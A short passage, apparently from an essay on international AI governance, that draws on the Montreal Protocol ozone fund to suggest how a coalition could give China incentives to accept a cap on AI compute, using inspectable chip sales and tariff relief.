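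The relief is the hardest part to copy. The ozone fund paid for equipment and substitutes that let factories stop using the harmful chemicals. In AI, the most obvious thing to offer China is chips, which it could use to break the limit. A coalition could sell China chips only for data centres that inspectors can visit, or deliver them in numbers too small to reach the cap. It could also offer something else Beijing wants, such as lower tariffs. If China broke the deal, Washington could raise tariffs again more easily than it could recover chips.
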